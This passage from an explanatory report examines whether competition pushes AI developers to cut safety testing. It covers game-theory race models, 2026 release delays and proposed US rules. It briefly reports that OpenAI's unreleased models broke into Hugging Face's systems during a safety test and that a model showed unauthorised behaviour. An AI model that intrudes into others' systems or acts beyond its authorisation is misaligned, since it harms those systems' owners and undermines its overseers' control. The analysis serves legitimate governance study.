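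This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For players whose last choice was Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for an effect of position only after their planned predictions had failed, and describe this part of the work as exploratory.

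The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to choose Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the extra points at no risk. An AI developer in second place still faces risk, because its model can do harm and the company can be sued.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much competition itself adds to risk-taking. The players were also individuals with a few pounds at stake and two minutes for each decision, while a company has lawyers, a board and a reputation. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on other people, which gives a developer less reason to be careful than the players had.

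### Delays in spite of competition

Developers held back models in 2026, so fear of rivals does not always prevail. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

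OpenAI did this while believing that delay was expensive. It described its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as having a competitive cost, and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). So a developer can fear for its lead and still wait. (OpenAI was also arguing for shared rules at the time, which gave it a reason to emphasise the cost.)

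However, OpenAI slowed down only after its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then added monitoring throughout development and stopped many research jobs until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI said it wasn't simply reacting to the breach, and it had also found that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Because the breach and this finding came within weeks of each other, it is hard to know what OpenAI would have done without the breach.

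That August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### What a failure costs

The Hugging Face breach gives some idea of how much a safety failure can slow a developer down. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, besides the training pauses, OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. If that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's experiments and the company bought no more computing power, Cotra's formula suggests that it would make discoveries about 9 percent more slowly. Over a year, it would lose about a month of progress, which is longer than most outside tests take.

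Fines are probably a smaller deterrent. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example when a large developer doesn't follow its own published safety framework. A developer is less likely to violate a framework that already allows for weaker safeguards. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a general-purpose AI developer's worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' revenue), or €15 million if that is more. A government can do more damage by stopping sales, as when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days.

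It is much less clear what a developer would owe in court if its model caused a disaster, or how many customers it would lose. Boeing lost nearly $19 billion over the MAX, but its customers knew the aircraft had crashed. If someone uses an AI model to plan an attack, investigators may struggle to prove which model helped, or that longer testing would have prevented the attack. A developer that doubts it would be held responsible has less reason to resist the pressure to release.

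### Do leaders or followers have more reason to cut tests?

A developer that is far ahead has the least reason to hurry. It can add a month of testing and still be first, and if its rivals depend on copying its model, the extra month may not shrink its lead at all. A developer that is far behind can't take the lead by releasing a few weeks sooner, though it may hurry for other reasons, such as running out of money.

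The pressure to cut testing is greatest when two developers are within a few weeks of each other, because the length of a test can decide which one comes first. Drugs that reached the market third did much worse than those that reached it second, so a developer in second place with a rival close behind also has a motive to hurry.

Some followers have cut tests. Boeing was behind Airbus when it cut 2,000 hours of retesting from the MAX. Google was behind OpenAI when it hurried to release Bard, although it's unclear how much testing it gave up. But OpenAI was one of the leading developers when its testers complained in 2025, so being near the front doesn't remove the pressure. The laboratory race's evidence on position is too fragile to settle the question.

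The evidence that a close race encourages shorter tests is somewhat better but still limited. The Financial Times' sources blamed competition for the cuts at OpenAI, players in the experiment copied their opponents' risky choices, and Anthropic promises to delay only while it has a significant lead or its competitors are careful too. None of this shows that a developer slightly behind is more tempted to shorten tests than one slightly ahead, and the leading American developers often swap those positions within a couple of months.

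## When does it pay to test, and would a rule for everyone help?

A developer considering another month of tests has to weigh the harm the tests might prevent against the lead it might lose. Both depend on what its rivals do, so researchers have turned to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another. Their models use invented numbers and can't be used to calculate how long a company should test. But they help researchers work out when a developer would like to wait but is afraid to, and whether a *common rule* (a testing or pacing requirement that binds every competing developer) would help.

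### How much safety can a leader afford?

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster.

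A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams can see each other's capability, and Alder is ahead of Birch by an amount Δ. If Alder chooses safety level s, Birch can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Birch would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it lets Alder win. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as e × s is no more than Δ, so the highest safety level Alder can choose without losing the race is

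safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With complete enmity and a lead of 0.2, Alder wins but has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. Alder keeps its place by giving up safety, and the size of its lead determines how much it has to give up.

Adding more teams raises the risk of disaster, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. Knowledge of rivals also raises the risk. The table shows the chance of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is complete.

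| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

If two teams know nothing about where they stand in the race, both choose a safety level of one half. A team that knows it is barely ahead cuts its safety almost to zero, while one that knows it is far ahead can choose a higher level. Close races are more common than big leads, so knowing the size of the lead reduces safety on average.

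Each team in this model decides once and can't react to what the others do. That is a reasonable picture of a single release, but AI developers release one system after another and can respond to each other.

### When can two rivals hold back?

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A *safety threshold*, the level of capability people know how to handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. If the more capable firm goes above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which grows or stays the same as that firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

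Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. The firms can race at full speed forever or *pace*, which in the simplest case means advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold.

Which of these is stable depends on the *effective hazard*, a single number for how dangerous racing is. (Stable here means that neither firm could do better by changing its own strategy.) There are two cutoffs:

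lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets by racing instead of pacing. If both firms race, each gains from its own extra capability and loses from its rival's, so the net benefit to each is α − β. Below the lower cutoff, that benefit outweighs the danger, and only racing is stable. A firm whose rival will race regardless compares the danger with the full α, because its own choice doesn't change the rival's capability. Above the upper cutoff, even that firm would gain by slowing down for a while, so only pacing is stable.

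Between the cutoffs, both are stable. For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is slightly ahead and considers waiting at the safety threshold. Whether it should wait depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. If the rival will also slow down, waiting leads to permanent safety and is worthwhile. If the rival will keep racing, the leader gets a short spell of safety but loses its lead, and its payoff is about 1.5 percent lower than if it had never waited.

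Pacing also means the leader gives up its whole lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower races until it draws level, and then the two advance together. A leader accepts this when the danger is great enough and the safety threshold isn't too far behind. If safety research is far behind, waiting for it would take too long, so the leader keeps racing despite the risk.

Between the cutoffs, a common rule could help both firms without making them give up anything they value, because they prefer pacing but may be stuck in a race since neither trusts the other. Above the upper cutoff, they already have good reasons to hold back. Below the lower cutoff, they would rather race and would probably fight the rule. It could still be a good idea there, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own lost profits, and a disaster would hurt many other people.

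Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain. A company whose investors want quick returns would find it harder.

### The trouble with hidden progress

All this assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. When Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between reaching a capability in-house and deploying it, restraint becomes harder to sustain. A firm that secretly returns to full speed gains 1 − g units of capability on its rival for each unit of time the lag lasts. If g is one half and the lag is four months, that firm is two months of full-speed progress ahead by the time its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but that won't close the gap.

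If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing is stable with a lag of any length. If it stays between the lower and upper cutoffs, pacing is stable only if the lag is short enough. If it is below the lower cutoff, no lag is tolerable.

This is a problem for delays that apply only to release. Suppose Alder and Birch both promise to slow their research, and both start holding finished models back for four months. Neither can tell from the other's products whether the other is slowing its research. The release delay lengthens the time between internal deployment and general release, which makes the more important promise, to slow research, harder to trust.

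Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic now has such evaluators. The case for them may be even stronger than the paper suggests, because this version of its model assumes that danger comes only from deployed capabilities, while real AI systems can also do harm inside the company.

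Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowledge of rivals raises the risk, which seems to contradict this, but the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. Alder has a reason to cut short its current tests if it hears that Birch will release next week, but it also has a reason to keep a long-term bargain if it knows that it would find out about any cheating. An evaluator could perhaps preserve the benefit of openness and avoid most of the harm by confirming that each developer is following the rule without telling the others how close it is to a release.

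### Releasing too early

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) studies the release decision by itself. Two firms start at the same time, and each month of development makes their models better and safer, but by less than the month before. The first to release gets more than half of the market.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model's quality after t months is 1 − e^(−0.2t), each month of delay makes the income worth 2 percent less, and the first firm to release gets 60 percent of the market. A firm without a rival would release after 12 months, at 91 percent of the best possible quality. If a rival plans to release in month 12, the firm can do better by releasing just before. The rival then has a reason to go earlier still, and the release date keeps getting earlier until going first is worth no more than letting the other firm go first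 and taking 40 percent of the market in month 12. That happens at about 3.6 months, when quality is only 51 percent.

Qi favors a minimum standard that every model must meet before release. At the right level, the standard removes the reward for hurrying, because neither firm can release a model that isn't ready, but that level is hard to choose. Qi points out that a vague standard may work like a simple delay, and that the EU's rules apply only in the EU, so a company could release earlier elsewhere.

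Qi also argues that a compulsory wait between finishing a model and releasing it would backfire if the developer couldn't change the model during the wait, because both firms would declare their models finished earlier and lock in a lower quality. This doesn't seem to follow from Qi's assumed payoffs. An equal wait reduces every payoff by the same proportion, so neither firm has a new reason to hurry. In the example, both would still finish at 3.6 months and then release the same mediocre model later. By this reasoning, such a wait is useless rather than harmful, though in practice it could reveal a fault serious enough to stop the release.

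The assumption that better models are always safer is also doubtful for frontier AI. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking, and more development could have made that problem worse.

### What can one developer achieve alone?

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they found that each additional firm leads all of them to spend a larger share on speed. They also found that if one firm credibly commits to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, because they no longer have to move as fast to keep up and a catastrophe would hurt them whoever caused it.

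If that is right, a developer that delays for safety may lose less of its lead than it fears. But the commitment has to be believable, and a promise that lasts only until a rival gets close is a weak one. In the same model, firms may keep racing even when they expect AI to do more harm than good, because they would suffer from a catastrophe anyway and might as well try to win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one developer's restraint achieves compared with a common rule. In its scenario, three developers start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and work toward AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three wipes out what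 all of them stood to gain.

| | Computing power for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace, the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | – | 57% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule at the developers' best joint pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

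The developer that slows down alone makes the same sacrifice as under the common rule but achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction. Its rivals also slow down, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would predict, but by less than it does.

Gan also finds that, even in theory, rivals don't always slow down when one developer does. In a close race between three developers, if one slows a little, the others also slow a little if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In the main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount.

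### Why waiting together is cheaper

The same model gives a test for when a delay is worthwhile. In Gan's main example, a month's delay lowers the expected payoff of a developer acting alone by about 2.75 percent, with 0.25 points coming from getting its money later and 2.5 from its worse odds of winning the prize. So the developer will wait only if its own delay raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at least 2.75 percent in relative terms, which in this example means from 25 percent to about 25.7 percent.

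If all three developers wait together, their odds against each other don't change. Each then loses only 0.25 percent from the month's delay, and the delay is worthwhile if the three delays together raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by more than that.

Suppose that each developer's month of tests would raise that chance by 1 percent, from 25 percent to 25.25 percent. No developer would test alone, since the 1 percent gain falls short of the 2.75 percent needed to justify it. If all three tested, the chance would rise by about 3 percent and each would lose 0.25 percent. A common rule would then make all three better off by their own reckoning, and they might well ask for one.

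### How far to trust the 69 months

Most of the numbers behind these results are assumptions, and some come from one group's judgment.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's worked example |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | the same example |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | 40% | the same example, adapted by Gan |
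| Share of computing power for research in a race | 50% | imposed by Gan |
| Share for safety research | 5%, fixed | assumed |
| Growth of computing power | doubles every six months | assumed |
| Prize, as a share of everything the developers stand to gain | 50% | assumed |
| Value of arriving early | a one-year head start multiplies the odds by 2.5 | fitted so that racing developers choose 50% |

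The 18 months are therefore an input, unlike the 69, which are a result. Gan assumed that competing developers spend half their computing power on research, then calculated how much they would have to care about winning to do so. The 2.75 percent also depends on that calculation. If the whole process takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of the prize fits, and the explanation fails.

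A common rule would still have an advantage if the estimated danger were much lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, whereas restraint by one developer would still leave the others racing.

A pace of 0.06 percent is also close to a halt in capability research for almost six years, which is hardly a testing rule. Gan leaves out what customers would lose by waiting that long for better AI. He also leaves out harm to people outside the industry, which would favour going slowly. The version that allows a delay of at most 12 months is closer to anything governments are considering, and in that version the risk falls from 75 to 47 percent.

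### What governments and companies have proposed

The American proposals range from promises to legal bans, and they don't all delay the same thing.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | nobody, since taking part is voluntary | release, by up to 30 days |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | six companies, by their own promise | nothing directly |
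| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | every frontier developer, if it becomes law | use of a new model to improve later ones, for 60 to 90 days at first |
| FRONTIER Act | frontier developers, if it becomes law | models that the government judges dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | frontier developers, if it becomes law | release, until the government approves |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | frontier developers, if it becomes law | dangerous models, and possibly growth in capabilities |

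The June order created a voluntary framework under which the government can get access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. Officials could test a model while the developer's own staff are still testing it, so the extra delay may be small. But if a leading company added the full 30 days and its closest rival didn't, it would lose about half of the 61-day lead that American developers have recently held over each other. The order rules out licensing, although *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government has been running something close to a licensing system in practice.

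Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It contains no penalties and no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

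Better audits could still reduce risk if they made companies put more effort into safety. Gan tests this with a generous assumption, that every developer raises its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. Racing developers then spend all the rest on capability research, and the risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent. If the developers also face a common limit on speed, the risk falls to about 4 percent.

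Amodei wants a federal law based on five principles, including risk assessments and evaluators inside companies. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training or internally deploying a frontier model. The waiting period is another of the five principles, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic waits only 14 days on its own, which fits the arithmetic above, since a company can accept a longer wait when its rivals have to wait too.

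How well this would protect each company's lead depends on the wording. Lifland quotes Amodei's condition that the wait apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, a follower whose model only equals the leader's would be exempt if the comparison is with the best existing model, but not if it is with the follower's own previous model.

Three bills in Congress go further than anything now in force. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government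 limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the race in Gan's main example is over by then.

An approval requirement applies to every developer, but it could still shorten the leader's lead if regulators take longer to approve the first model with a new ability, as they have with the first medical device of its kind.

### Would foreign developers gain?

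An American law doesn't bind a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou. Anthropic accepted part of this objection in June 2026, when it said it would support a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped "under the same conditions", as Fortune (2026) reported. It also wanted a credible way to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American.

The objection is weaker against rules that delay only release. Such rules let American research continue, and they keep new models away from Chinese developers that would train on their answers. Chinese companies could win customers during the delay, but the American capability lead wouldn't necessarily shrink.

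Waiting to use a model in research is different because it slows American progress itself. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days. Chinese developers have recently taken an average of 194 days to match an American record, so on those figures the United States would keep about a third of its lead. It would keep more if Chinese developers depend heavily on American discoveries, since they would slow down as well.

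Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's view that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei backs three bills on access to chips. But in his September essay, he wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it provided "even an extra year or two", which is much longer than the current lead.

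Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. If a few extra months are enough, an American rule could provide them without giving up the lead, but a lead of months is too short to allow for years of research.

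### Would the rule protect the companies that are already ahead?

Fudenberg and Koh note that critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The accounting for Alder and Birch partly supports this worry, since equal testing preserves a leader's lead over a close rival and can lengthen its release lead over a follower that copies it. The cost of assessments is also a greater burden for a small company than for a large one.

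An exemption for small developers would help with the cost, but if it covered a company near the frontier, the rule would no longer apply to all the leading competitors. Amodei's proposal would at least keep companies that comply liable in court for harm caused by carelessness. Lotz adds that he wants states to be free in most areas to pass stricter laws.

The companies' motives for wanting rules are also open to question. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't believe Anthropic's call for a way to slow down was genuine. Bueno de Mesquita offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the companies being sincere or scheming. A company may want a common rule because it would like to be more careful but would fall behind if it did so alone. That motive is selfish, but it doesn't make the rule a bad one.

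In most of the race models, fewer competitors means less danger. In Gan's main example, the risk is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. A rule that kept newcomers out could therefore make the race safer, but it could also make AI more expensive and give a few companies more power, and none of these models includes those harms.

### Could companies simply agree to wait?

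If a law is slow to arrive, the leading developers could agree among themselves. But antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and a joint promise to delay new products looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Even the Accord could raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set safety standards.

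Gan points to Justice Department antitrust guidance under which courts weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting instead of condemning them automatically. He thinks it makes sense to treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless.

A private agreement would also be easy to break. A developer that secretly used a new model for research during the wait would improve its odds just as it would without an agreement, and its rivals might not find out for months. Outsiders can confirm a release date from public announcements, but they would need access inside the company to check whether it was following a research ban. A law could require that access, and companies obeying the same law wouldn't have to make a deal with one another.
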